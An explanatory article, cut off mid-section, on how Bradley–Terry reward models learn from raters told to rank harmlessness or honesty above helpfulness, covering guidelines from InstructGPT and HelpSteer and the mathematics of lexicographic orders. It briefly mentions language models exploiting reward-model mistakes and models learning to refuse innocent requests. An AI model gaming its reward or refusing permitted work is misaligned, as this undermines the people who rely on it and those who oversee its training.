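# What Bradley–Terry reward models learn when raters are told to put harmlessness or honesty first

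## What is a Bradley–Terry reward model, and what is a strict priority?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number. Developers of language models fit it to people's choices between pairs of responses, then train a language model to write responses that get high numbers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is appealing because comparing responses is easier than grading them. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may not know whether a response deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two responses is better.

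Raters follow developers' guidelines as well as their own taste. A guideline may name several criteria and put one first, such as harmlessness above helpfulness. The rater then applies at least two criteria in order of priority, but the reward model has to express the result as a single number for each response.

### From a rater's choice to a trained model

The usual example is InstructGPT, a set of models that OpenAI built from its language model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). About 40 contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four responses yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. The team dropped the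 ties and fitted a reward model to the remaining pairs, which came from about 33,000 prompts. Finally, the language model wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to raise the scores.

The reward model is a converted language model. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, which they normally read at the end of the response. According to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the raters who supply the labels are usually human annotators, a carefully prompted language model, or both.

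One restraint applies in the last stage. A language model that chases the score without limit can end up with responses that exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the one that imitated the contractors' answers. In the form that Raheja and Pochhi (2026) give in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, training maximises

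average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, π is the language model in training, π_ref is the reference model, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The number β sets how strongly π is penalized for moving away from π_ref.

### The Bradley–Terry formula and its loss

The step from choices to scores needs a model of how people choose. Nearly everyone uses one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which statisticians have long used to rank sports teams from the results of their matches. It gives each response a score and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference between two scores:

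P(rater prefers A to B, given prompt x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The score difference is the natural logarithm of the odds that the rater prefers A.

To fit the scores, developers minimise the Bradley–Terry loss, which *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) calls the default objective for reward modelling. For each pair it is

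loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

and training lowers its average over all pairs. If the two scores are equal, the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response is ahead by 1.10, the loss falls to 0.29, and if it is behind by 1.10 the loss is 1.39.

Suppose 100 raters compare responses A and B, and 75 choose A. If d is the score of A minus the score of B, the average loss is −0.75 log σ(d) − 0.25 log σ(−d). Its slope is σ(d) − 0.75, so the loss is lowest where σ(d) = 0.75, which gives d = ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. If 90 raters had chosen A, d would be ln 9, or about 2.20. The raters didn't say how much better A was, so the size of the gap comes entirely from how often they agreed.

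*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions needed to read that gap as a difference in quality. Every response must have a fixed true value. Each rater adds a personal bias to that value and picks the response that then looks higher, and the difference between a rater's two biases must follow a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, raters agree more often when the difference in value is larger. Real choices do not always fit these assumptions. Raheja and Pochhi point out that people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A when different attributes decide different comparisons, and no set of scores can reproduce that cycle.

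The example with 100 raters is also artificial because, as Sun and colleagues observe, a response in reward modelling is typically compared with only one other response, once. By contrast, the public "arena" rankings of chatbots drew on more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model. With so little data on each response, the network has to predict a response's score from features of the text, using what it learned from other pairs. It will therefore carry over whatever balance between helpfulness and harmlessness it learns from some pairs to others.

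### What the numbers mean

The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Scores of 2.1 and 1.0 give the same predicted probabilities as scores of 102.1 and 101.0. Zhao proves that adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt, even a different constant for each prompt, leaves every predicted probability unchanged, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. The zero point is therefore arbitrary. A score of −1 does not mark a response as bad, and no score marks the border between safe and unsafe. The InstructGPT team shifted its scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero, but only for convenience before the last stage of training. Developers who want zero to have a meaning need further labels and often a second network, called a cost model.

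The sizes of the gaps are another matter. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, since that is enough to pick out the best one. This holds for choosing from a list. It does not hold for training with the penalty described above, whose ideal solution has a known form:

π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

A score gap of d therefore multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(d/β). With β = 1, the gap of ln 3 makes A three times as likely relative to B as it was in the reference model. With β = 0.1, the factor is 3^10, or 59,049. Actual training only approximates this solution, but the formula shows why the size of the gap matters, as well as which score is higher.

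### Helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proposed the three criteria that recur in this field. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for any details it needs. A harmless assistant is not offensive or discriminatory and does not help with dangerous acts. An honest assistant gives accurate information, expresses a suitable degree of uncertainty, and is candid about what it knows and can do.

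These rating criteria are less precise than they sound. Harm often depends on what somebody later does with a text. The InstructGPT team at first asked raters whether an output was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because it required too much speculation and replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the output denigrates a protected class. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit.

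Honesty is harder to judge because it depends on whether speakers say what they believe, and a rater sees only the answer. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) distinguishes honesty from accuracy, which is whether those beliefs are true. A model that internally represents Lyon as the capital of France and answers "Lyon" is honest but wrong. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that they could not infer the beliefs of a "big black box", so they measured truthfulness instead, meaning whether the model's statements about the world are true. Techniques for reading a model's internal states can sometimes do better, but where they fail, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined".

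When a guideline puts honesty first, the reward model learns from raters' judgements about truthfulness, which contain errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may reward a confident tone in an answer that is wrong. This error differs from ignoring the priority, although it produces the same label.

### Strict priority and weighted sum

Askell and colleagues expected the three criteria to conflict, most obviously when a user wants help with something harmful, and thought the best behaviour would be a compromise between them. A strict priority allows no such compromise. Mathematicians call it a lexicographic order, after the way a dictionary sorts words, where the second letter counts only when the first letters are the same. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) defines it for lists of any length, with the first entry that differs deciding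 the order. With harmlessness first and helpfulness second, response A ranks above response B if A is more harmless, or if the two are equally harmless and A is more helpful.

A weighted sum multiplies the score on each criterion by a fixed weight and adds the results. Suppose a user asks how to clean a stained bathroom. Response A recommends little besides mild soap. Response B gives a full and effective method with a strong cleaner but doesn't mention opening a window. On scales from 0 to 10, A gets 8 for harmlessness and 3 for helpfulness, and B gets 7 for harmlessness and 9 for helpfulness.

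| Rule | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights 0.5 harmlessness, 0.5 helpfulness | 5.5 | 8.0 | B |
| Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | 7.0 | 7.4 | B |
| Weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 7.5 | 7.2 | A |
| Strict priority for harmlessness | 8, then 3 | 7, then 9 | A |

Every weighted sum has an exchange rate, the amount of helpfulness that makes up for the loss of one point of harmlessness. With weights of 0.8 on harmlessness and 0.2 on helpfulness, the rate is 4, and B wins because it gains six points of helpfulness for the one point of harmlessness it loses. At 0.9 and 0.1 the rate is 9 and A wins. The sum is still not a strict priority, because B would win again if A led by only half a point of harmlessness. A strict priority has no exchange rate, so no gain in helpfulness can make up for any loss of harmlessness.

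The choice of weights affects what a trained model writes. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) compares two versions of a small model on a request for sexually explicit writing. The version with a harmlessness weight of 0.8 refused outright. The version with equal weights also declined to write anything explicit but offered a romantic scene instead.

One reason to use a priority is that users find it much easier to put objectives in order than to give each a precise weight, as *A Novel Multi-Objective Evolutionary Algorithm for Counterfactual Generation* (2025) argues. Huang, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *SPA*, add that fixed weights ignore context, so the same weights can be too cautious for one request and dangerously permissive for another.

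The objection to a strict priority is that, read literally, it gives absurd results. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the example of a robot whose highest rule is "do not kill". It may refuse to drive out for coffee because every drive carries some chance of a fatal accident. Two common repairs soften the rule. One treats small differences on the higher criterion as ties. The other, which Huang and colleagues use in their definition of "priority alignment", requires the first criterion to reach a set threshold before the second counts. These repairs can change which answer wins. With a threshold of 7 for harmlessness, for example, both bathroom answers pass and B wins.

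A strict priority is less absurd for raters than for the robot because raters use coarse scales. The InstructGPT contractors answered yes or no to questions such as whether an output gave harmful advice. Most pairs of responses to everyday requests will tie on a yes-or-no scale, so helpfulness decides between them even under a strict priority.

### Where a priority shows

A strict priority and a weighted sum with positive weights pick the same winner when one response is better on both criteria or when the responses tie on the higher-priority one. They can disagree only on a conflict pair, in which one response is better on the higher-priority criterion and the other is better on the lower-priority one. The bathroom answers are such a pair. Ordinary data may contain few conflict pairs, so a reward model could predict raters' choices well on it whether or not the model follows the priority.

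A priority violation is a label or score that favours the response the stated priority ranks lower, here B. Violations in labels and scores should be counted separately. If a rater chooses B against the guideline, the reward model may or may not learn this lapse. The reward model can also score B above A when no rater made such a choice, because it scores new responses using what it learned from the features of old ones.

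*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists "scalar collapse" among the limitations of Bradley–Terry reward models. All dimensions of quality go into one number, so a safe but unhelpful response forces a trade-off. A strict priority forbids that trade-off. If developers use the Bradley–Terry loss to fit a single score to choices made under a strict priority, will the score keep the priority on new conflict pairs, or will it let enough helpfulness make up for a loss of harmlessness or honesty? Would separate scores, or a different way of combining them, do better?

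## What do rating guidelines tell raters to put first?

Published guidelines vary widely in what they tell raters to put first. Some put helpfulness first, and some omit harmlessness. Those that put harmlessness first tend to add an exception or leave an important word undefined.

### InstructGPT's two opposite orders

The InstructGPT team told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished models.

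The long excerpt in Ouyang and colleagues' paper comes from the evaluation instructions, so the two sets of instructions are easy to confuse. The reward model learned from choices that raters made under the other set. If its scores favour a helpful but harmful response, that fits the order those raters followed, so it is not evidence that the Bradley–Terry loss fails to preserve a harmlessness-first priority.

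The team was considering whether to put truthfulness and harmlessness first during training as well, mainly by teaching the model to refuse some requests. It saw two difficulties. Applications carry different levels of risk, so developers would probably want to adjust a model's refusals after training. A model might also learn to refuse innocent requests.

The evaluation order is not a strict priority either. Raters had to prefer the more truthful and harmless output "in most cases", but they had to rate the more helpful output higher if three conditions all held:

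- it was much more helpful than the other output
- it was only slightly less truthful or harmless
- the task did not seem to be in a "high stakes domain", such as loan applications, therapy, or medical or legal advice

A large gain in helpfulness can therefore make up for a small loss of truthfulness or harmlessness, provided the stakes are low. The team put no numbers on "much" and "slightly", so each rater had to decide how much helpfulness made up for a given loss. Exceptions of this kind can make a rater's preferences cyclic, so that the rater prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

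Truthfulness and harmlessness also share first place. If two outputs were about equally helpful but one was untruthful and the other harmful, raters had to judge which was more likely to harm the end user, and to mark a tie if the task didn't make this clear. For borderline cases, the team suggested asking which output one would rather receive from a customer assistant, which is a single overall judgement in which helpfulness counts again.

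The team wrote a separate rule for a test of toxic language, in which the model had to continue a sentence that might already be rude or violent. If all the continuations were plausible, raters had to rank them by toxicity first, so a slightly more plausible continuation lost if it was also slightly more toxic. This is close to a strict order that applies once every output passes a threshold for plausibility, but the instructions define that threshold inconsistently. They introduce a scale from 0 to 2 and describe a plausible output as one that would score 2, then define a plausibility scale that runs from 1, for a continuation that makes no sense, to 7.

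All 19 contractors who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, 11 of them strongly. They may still have drawn the line between "slightly" and "much" in different places.

### HelpSteer2: four criteria in order

Researchers at the chip company NVIDIA published a more explicit order with a public dataset of human choices. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, told raters to judge responses by four criteria in this order, with trade-offs going to the higher one:

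1. Instruction following: does the response do everything the prompt asks?
2. Correctness: is it accurate and complete?
3. Formatting: does it use lists, tables and the like where they suit the answer?
4. Clarity: is it easy to understand and free of padding?

Some of what other guidelines call honesty appears here under correctness. Raters had to prefer responses that challenge a false premise or express uncertainty when a question has no definite answer. But correctness comes second, so the order, read literally, favours a response that meets every request but contains an error over an accurate response that misses one request. Within the first criterion, the core instruction counts for more than the details.

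Harmlessness is not on the list, but the team's best reward model still scored 95.1% on the safety part of RewardBench, a test in which a reward model has to choose between refusing an unsafe request and complying with it. The preference for refusals presumably came from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the finished Meta chat model that the team started from, so a reward model can appear to follow a priority that its raters were never given.

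Raters also recorded whether the preferred response was slightly better, better or much better. They could choose "slightly better" only if the responses did not differ in instruction following or correctness. The strength of a label therefore gives a little information about which criterion decided it, but only a little, because a major difference in formatting could also earn "much better". The ordinary Bradley–Terry loss does not use this information. When Wang and colleagues multiplied each pair's loss by its preference strength, from 1 to 3, overall accuracy on RewardBench rose from 91.5% to 92.7%.

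The paper prints four worked examples, and none is a conflict pair, so raters who studied only these would never have seen anyone give up a lower criterion to keep a higher one. In the example of a "much better" response, the prompt asks for a list with lower-case letters as markers. The losing response uses capitals and also gets facts about respiration wrong, so the winner is better on both of the top criteria.

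### How far the raters agreed

Three to five people judged each HelpSteer2 pair. Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage neutral ratings, so raters had to pick the better response unless they declared neither response valid. Each choice was converted to a number from −3, if the first response was much better, to 3, if the second was much better, with no zero.

The team measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. This version penalizes a disagreement between −3 and 3 much more than one between −1 and 1. On the raw labels kappa was 0.489, which is usually called moderate. The team then filtered the data in three steps:

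- For each pair, it kept the three labels closest to one another and discarded the rest.
- It dropped the pair if those three labels still spanned more than two points. This removed 10% of the pairs and, together with the first step, raised kappa to 0.843.
- It averaged the three labels and dropped the pair if the average rounded to zero. This removed another 22% and raised kappa to 0.878.

The procedure left 7,118 pairs, about 70% of the original tasks. The 0.878 measures agreement among the labels left after the procedure removed disagreement, so it can't show how consistently people apply the guideline. The 0.489 is a better measure of that, although it also counts disagreements between raters who chose the same winner but differed on how strongly they preferred it.

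Suppose four people judge a conflict pair and give −2, −2, −1 and 2. The filter discards the 2, and the pair enters the dataset as a clear win for the first response. The filter keeps labels that are close to one another, regardless of the guideline's order of priorities, so it removes a mistake if the fourth rater ignored the guideline but the only correct label if the other three did. It also turns a three-to-one split into a unanimous choice, which affects the score gap because the Bradley–Terry loss sets the size of that gap by how often raters agree.

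If three raters label a pair −1, −1 and 1, the average is about −0.33, which rounds to zero, so filtering removes the pair even though two raters chose the same response. Raters probably split most often on conflict pairs, because one rater may follow the priority order while another chooses a response that is much better on a lower criterion. If so, filtering removes a larger share of conflict pairs than of other pairs, and conflict pairs are the ones from which a reward model could learn the priority order.

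### HelpSteer3: a different order

NVIDIA's next dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), is more than four times as large, with 40,476 pairs and over 6,400 raters. It keeps the forced choice and uses a similar filter, with a reported kappa of 0.890 after filtering. But the order has changed to put overall helpfulness first, followed by correctness, clarity, length and simplicity of language. Within correctness, instruction following still comes before factual accuracy.

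The new first criterion is an overall score from 1 to 5 that "accounts for all other axes", and it was supposed to drive the choice between responses. If a thorough response with a small error gets a 5 and a thinner response with no errors gets a 4, the first response wins, even though correctness is second on the list, behind only the overall score. Raters therefore make most of the decision when they set the overall score, by weighing the other criteria against one another with their own weights, even though the list has the form of a strict priority order.

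In one of the guideline's examples, raters are told to weigh errors by their impact instead of counting them. If the question is who won the 2024 European football championship, they should prefer a response with the right winner but the wrong date and city to one with the wrong winner but the right date and city.

Raters were supposed to consider length only when responses tied on every higher-ranked criterion, yet 31.2% of their written reasons contain a word such as "concise" or "detailed". This is weak evidence that they departed from the order, because a rater who praises a detailed answer may mean that it is complete, which counts as correctness.

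Different groups of raters also applied the same guideline differently. Raters hired through Scale AI, who judged general, science and coding prompts, mostly rated one response "better" than the other. Raters hired through Translated, who judged the multilingual prompts, gave more hedged answers, so their averages cluster around zero. Wang and colleagues suspect that the companies trained their raters differently, or that the multilingual prompts were easier and produced more similar responses.

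HelpSteer3 avoids the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. It filtered out unsafe material in advance and required raters to skip any remaining request for unsafe content or for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. This rule applied whatever the user's purpose, even if a novelist wanted to know how a fictional hero could build a bomb. The skipped requests are largely the ones for which InstructGPT's evaluators had to hold most firmly to truthfulness and harmlessness.

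### Ordered instructions to AI judges

When a language model does the rating, its guideline is a prompt of a few sentences. *Constitutional AI* (2022), an early example from Anthropic, lists such instructions. One tells the model to choose the response that is "the most helpful, honest, and harmless" but doesn't rank the three qualities. Several others tell it to choose only by which response is less harmful or more ethical, so helpfulness doesn't count even as a tiebreaker.

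Raters who compared the finished models in *Constitutional AI* had to prefer the less evasive response when two were equally harmless. *Constitutional AI* gives this rule as the reason why a model trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness did not have a larger lead in harmlessness ratings over a model trained only for helpfulness. The more cautious model dodged questions, so it lost ties. The harmlessness ratings therefore include some credit for being forthcoming.

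Banerjee (2025) gave harmlessness nearly strict priority over helpfulness in *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe*, a doctoral thesis on the safety of language models across cultures. Banerjee told an AI judge to choose the more harmless of two responses, and to choose the more helpful one only if they were equally harmless. The judge could also declare a tie. Banerjee trained language models directly on these choices, without a separate reward model.

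Much of Banerjee's prompt appeared earlier in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024), including the definitions of helpful and harmless responses and the advice about how to judge answers that break off in the middle. The instruction there was to choose the response that was "more helpful and more harmless", with neither quality ranked first. The ranking was added later, and in Banerjee's prompt it comes directly after the original instruction.

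*ETA* (2024), a paper on models that read both images and text, evaluated responses with a close variant of the prompt that told the judge to pick the more helpful response "if both are harmless". This differs from Banerjee's rule. If both responses are harmless and one is slightly more cautious, the judge in *ETA* should pick the more helpful one, while Banerjee's judge should pick the more cautious one. If both are harmful and one is worse, Banerjee's judge should pick the less harmful one, but the prompt in *ETA* has no rule for choosing.

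Both prompts put harmlessness first but define it partly by tone, as showing empathy and respect and avoiding offensive language. A judge that applied this definition literally could pass polite instructions for making a weapon, even if it followed the order strictly.

It is hard to tell from the finished labels which criterion a judge put first. For *SPA-VL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4V choose between responses on both harmlessness and helpfulness, asking it twice with the responses swapped to cancel any position bias. A separate classifier marked 42.2% of the rejected responses and 11.7% of the chosen ones in the training data as unsafe. GPT-4V may have chosen those unsafe responses because their helpfulness outweighed the harm or because the alternatives were worse, or the classifier may have been wrong.

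### Weights that change with the prompt

Some developers reject a fixed order because the right balance depends on the request. In *Pragma-VL*, Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o score each response for helpfulness and harmlessness from −2 to 2 and choose one of five pairs of weights. A request purely about being helpful got weights of 1.0 for helpfulness and 0.0 for harmlessness, and a neutral one got 0.5 for each.

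GPT-4o repeated this five times for each response. The team took the majority vote for the scores, but found that doing the same for the weights often gave lopsided data, from which a reward model learned one fixed balance. It therefore adjusted the weights:

final weights = base weights + s · (target weights − base weights)

The target gives more weight to whichever criterion GPT-4o scored more consistently. The number s is a random value between 0 and 1 that tends to be larger when the criteria differ more in consistency. Suppose the base weights are 0.5 and 0.5, and GPT-4o's five scores agree on helpfulness but not on harmlessness. If the target weights are 0.75 for helpfulness and 0.25 for harmlessness, and s is 0.4, the final weights are 0.6 and 0.4.

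Doubt about whether a response is harmful makes harmlessness count for less. That is a reasonable way to handle noisy scores, but someone who puts harmlessness first would want doubt to make it count for more. The method also never gives harmlessness strict priority. If both weights are positive, a large enough gain on the other score can offset a loss in harmlessness. With weights of 1.0 and 0.0, harmlessness has no effect, even when two responses tie on the other score.

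Wen and colleagues found these labels hard to learn with a single score. On pairs whose labelled scores differed by at least 2, a reward model with a single output picked the right winner 79.1% of the time. A model that also learned to predict helpfulness and harmlessness separately was right 96.3% of the time.

### Where a written order becomes inexact

Which of the two bathroom answers a rater should prefer depends on the wording of the guidelines. Response A, which suggests a mild soap, is slightly more harmless, but Response B, which suggests a strong cleaner and doesn't advise opening a window, is much more helpful.

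| Instruction | Likely winner |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT, training labels | B |
| InstructGPT, final evaluations | B if the extra harm seems slight and the stakes low, otherwise A |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | B, which does more of what the user asked |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | B, unless the missing warning pulls down its overall score |
| Judge in *ETA* | B if both count as harmless |
| Banerjee's judge | A, or B if they count as equally harmless |
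| Wen and colleagues | B with equal weights, A if harmlessness gets 0.9 |

The result for Banerjee's judge depends on the word "equally", which the prompt doesn't define. On a scale from 0 to 10, the responses differ and A wins. On a yes-or-no scale, both are probably harmless, so they tie and B wins. The same label can be a priority violation on one scale and correct on another, so the scale has to be fixed before anyone can count violations in such labels.

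Forced choices cause a different problem. HelpSteer raters had to prefer the shorter of two tied responses, so some labels reflect only length. The InstructGPT team avoided this by encouraging ties and then dropping them from the reward model's training data, but the model then couldn't learn from those ties that some responses are equally good. In both cases, a label shows which response won but not which criterion decided it. Decoupled labels, with separate ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness, would preserve that information.

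An exception makes rater lapses harder to detect. Under the InstructGPT evaluation rule, the same label, B, can come from a rater who ignored the priority or from one who applied the exception correctly after deciding that a missing warning was a slight harm.

Whether a request is high-stakes is just as open to interpretation. Cleaning a bathroom is an ordinary chore, but fumes from a strong cleaner in a closed room can injure someone, so two careful raters could disagree about whether a question about it is high-stakes. The reward model is trained on the prompt and the rater's choice but not on this judgement, so it can infer which order of priorities the rater applied only from the wording of the request.

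## Can one score represent a strict priority?

A single score can represent a strict priority for harmlessness over helpfulness if harmlessness comes in separate levels. If harmlessness varies continuously, no score can preserve that priority for every possible pair of responses. If a guideline lets a large gain in helpfulness outweigh a slight harm, raters' choices can form a cycle, which no score can reproduce. These results concern only whether a suitable score exists, not whether training would find it.

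### Separate levels and a large weight

Suppose raters mark each response as harmful (0) or harmless (1) and rate its helpfulness from 0 to 10. Take the score

M × harmlessness + helpfulness

where M is a fixed number. With M = 11, the least helpful harmless response scores 11 and the most helpful harmful response scores 10, so every harmless response beats every harmful one. Within a level, helpfulness decides. With M = 10 those two responses tie, and with M = 8 a harmful response rated 10 for helpfulness beats a harmless one rated 1, by 10 to 9. The score keeps the order for all possible ratings exactly when M exceeds the range of helpfulness.

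The same M works for any number of levels, because neighbouring levels are the hardest to keep apart. If harmlessness takes whole numbers from 0 to 10, the two bathroom answers and a more extreme pair score as follows, with harmlessness written first:

| M | A (8, 3) | B (7, 9) | (8, 0) | (7, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35 | 37 | 32 | 38 |
| 9 | 75 | 72 | 72 | 73 |
| 11 | 91 | 86 | 88 | 87 |

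The values 4 and 9 are the exchange rates that came from weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and of 0.9 and 0.1. At 9 the bathroom answers come out in the right order but the extreme pair does not. At 11 both do. The score is still a weighted sum with an exchange rate, but one level of harmlessness now costs 11 points of helpfulness, and no response can gain more than 10. (This holds when the level is certain. A 5% chance of losing a level costs only 0.55 points on average.)

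Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, use the same construction for a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats. A filmgoer wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far left as possible. The score 50 × row − column + 1 represents these preferences because moving back one row adds 50, while moving along a row changes the score by at most 49. The worst seat in the second row therefore scores 51, one more than the best seat in the first row.

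Any complete and transitive preference over a finite set can be represented by a score. Complete means that the person can compare every pair, and transitive means that someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, also likes A at least as much as C. We can build the score by giving the least preferred options a 1, the least preferred of the rest a 2, and so on.

Each extra criterion makes the top weight larger. Three criteria rated in whole numbers from 0 to 10 need weights such as 121, 11 and 1, and a list of four, like the one in HelpSteer2, would need 1,331 for the first. If helpfulness has no upper limit, no fixed M is large enough. *On the Utility Function Representability of Lexicographic Preferences* (Shi, Wang and Zhang, 2020) solves this by applying the logistic function to the lower criterion. The score "level + σ(helpfulness)" keeps the order because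 σ never reaches 1, but it barely separates very helpful responses. Two responses at the same level with helpfulness of 10 and 12 would differ by about 0.00004 in score, so a Bradley–Terry model would give each an almost equal chance of being preferred.

### Continuous scales and Debreu's theorem

A weight of M = 11 is enough only if harmlessness scores differ by whole points. If two responses can differ by half a point, M has to exceed 20. For a tenth of a point it has to exceed 100, and for a thousandth, 10,000. No finite weight is enough if the differences can be arbitrarily small.

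A cleverer formula wouldn't help. The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1954 that no real-valued score represents a lexicographic order over two continuous criteria. The proof that Osborne and Rubinstein give runs as follows, with both criteria on a scale from 0 to 1:

1. Assume that some score u(harmlessness, helpfulness) does keep the order.
2. Pick any harmlessness level h. At that level a response with helpfulness 1 beats one with helpfulness 0, so u(h, 1) is greater than u(h, 0). The two scores are the ends of an interval on the number line.
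3. Pick a higher level g. Its least helpful response beats the most helpful response at h, so u(g, 0) is greater than u(h, 1). The interval for g therefore lies entirely above the interval for h, and no two levels have overlapping intervals.
4. Every interval contains a rational number, meaning a fraction of two whole numbers. Choose one for each level. Since the intervals don't overlap, every level gets a different fraction.
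5. Georg Cantor showed that a numbered list can include all the fractions but can't include all the points between 0 and 1. There are more levels than fractions, so the assumption in step 1 is false.

Shi and colleagues found that one score can represent a lexicographic order if and only if every criterion except the least important has countably many levels, meaning that a numbered list could include them all. So when harmlessness is ranked above helpfulness, helpfulness can vary continuously but harmlessness can't.

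Read literally, the theorem doesn't rule out a score for a language model's responses. Responses are finite strings of text, so they are countable, meaning that a numbered list could include all of them. Tversky (1969) notes in *Intransitivity of Preferences* that transitivity is enough to guarantee a score when the options are countable.

However, such a score might have to jump sharply between responses that are almost equally harmless, and neural networks are badly suited to that. Suppose a reward model represents harmlessness and helpfulness as continuous quantities, and its score varies continuously with both. Under a strict priority, a response with helpfulness 0 must outscore one with helpfulness 10 whenever it is even slightly more harmless. By continuity, the unhelpful response must then score at least as high when the two are equally harmless, but the priority requires the helpful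 one to win that tie. A continuous score must therefore either ignore helpfulness in ties or let it outweigh very small differences in harmlessness.

A single score can represent a strict priority if it can include infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive fraction. Rizza uses them to give scores for the lexicographic order of the plane. Similarly, a score equal to harmlessness plus an infinitesimal times helpfulness would keep harmlessness strictly first. This is of little use to developers, because they train reward models with ordinary numbers.

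Rounding is more practical. Shi and colleagues show that one score can represent a strict priority if every criterion except the last is rounded to whole levels. The cut-offs are arbitrary. Rounding to the nearest whole number separates 7.4 from 7.6 but puts 7.6 and 8.4 together. However, each response gets a fixed level that doesn't depend on which response it is compared with.

### Exceptions that produce a cycle

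A rule that ignores slight differences between two responses can make the choices inconsistent, even though it seems similar to rounding. For example, a guideline might tell raters to prefer the more harmless response unless the other is only slightly less harmless and much more helpful, an exception like the one in InstructGPT's evaluation instructions. In this example, "slightly less harmless" means one level lower, and "much more helpful" means three points higher.

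| Response | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 4 |
| C | 1 | 7 |

B beats A because it is three points more helpful and only one level less harmless. C beats B for the same reason. But C is two levels less harmless than A, which is more than a slight difference, so the exception doesn't apply and A beats C. Although the rater followed the guideline in every comparison, no single score can represent these preferences, because it would have to put B above A, C above B and A above C.

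If raters compare the three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when all three scores are equal. At the minimum, each response's predicted total wins must match its actual total. Each response wins one of its two pairings, and equal scores also predict an average of one win in two. The model therefore gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of winning, although the raters were unanimous, and its average loss is 0.69, the same as for guessing.

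If raters compare some pairs more often than others, the tie breaks in a direction that depends on those frequencies and not on the guideline. Suppose they compare A with B and B with C twice as often as A with C. The scores that minimize the loss then put C 0.53 above B and B 0.53 above A, so the model predicts that raters would choose C over A 74% of the time, even though all of them chose A. If they instead compare A with C twice as often as each of the other pairs, A gets the highest score, and the model predicts that raters would choose it over C 70% of the time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) makes the general point that a reward model's scores depend on which responses people compared. Responses sampled from one language model may often be close in harmlessness. If so, the first pattern, which gives the most harmful response the highest score,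 seems more likely than the second.

If the rule produces a cycle among A, B and C, a rater who ranks all three in a single order has to go against the rule on at least one pair, and the ranking won't show the cycle. InstructGPT's contractors ranked responses this way for the training data.

Tversky described the same kind of cycle in 1969. In his example, an employer cares most about intelligence but knows that test scores are unreliable, so the employer treats candidates within 3 IQ points of each other as equal and picks the more experienced one. If each candidate in a chain is slightly brighter and less experienced than the one before, the employer prefers each to the next. But the small differences in intelligence can add up until the employer prefers the last candidate to the first. Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. In *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from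 Preferences*, Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar (2022) construct a similar cycle from thresholds on two criteria and give it as one reason for learning several ordered rewards.

The problem extends beyond sharp thresholds. Tversky considered people who compare options one criterion at a time and add up the advantages. With three or more criteria, their choices are guaranteed to be transitive only if each advantage counts in proportion to its size, which amounts to a weighted sum. So if raters add up advantages this way, a guideline on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness that gives slight differences less than proportional weight will produce a cycle of preferences among some responses.

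### Evidence that people choose in cycles

One of Tversky's experiments resembled a rating task. Students chose between imaginary college applicants with percentile ranks for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Tversky told them that intellectual ability mattered most, that the other two had some value, and that the ranks might not be perfectly reliable. Of 36 students, 15 tended to ignore small differences in ability and follow large ones. Tversky gave these 15 a second test, with profiles built around each student's apparent threshold.

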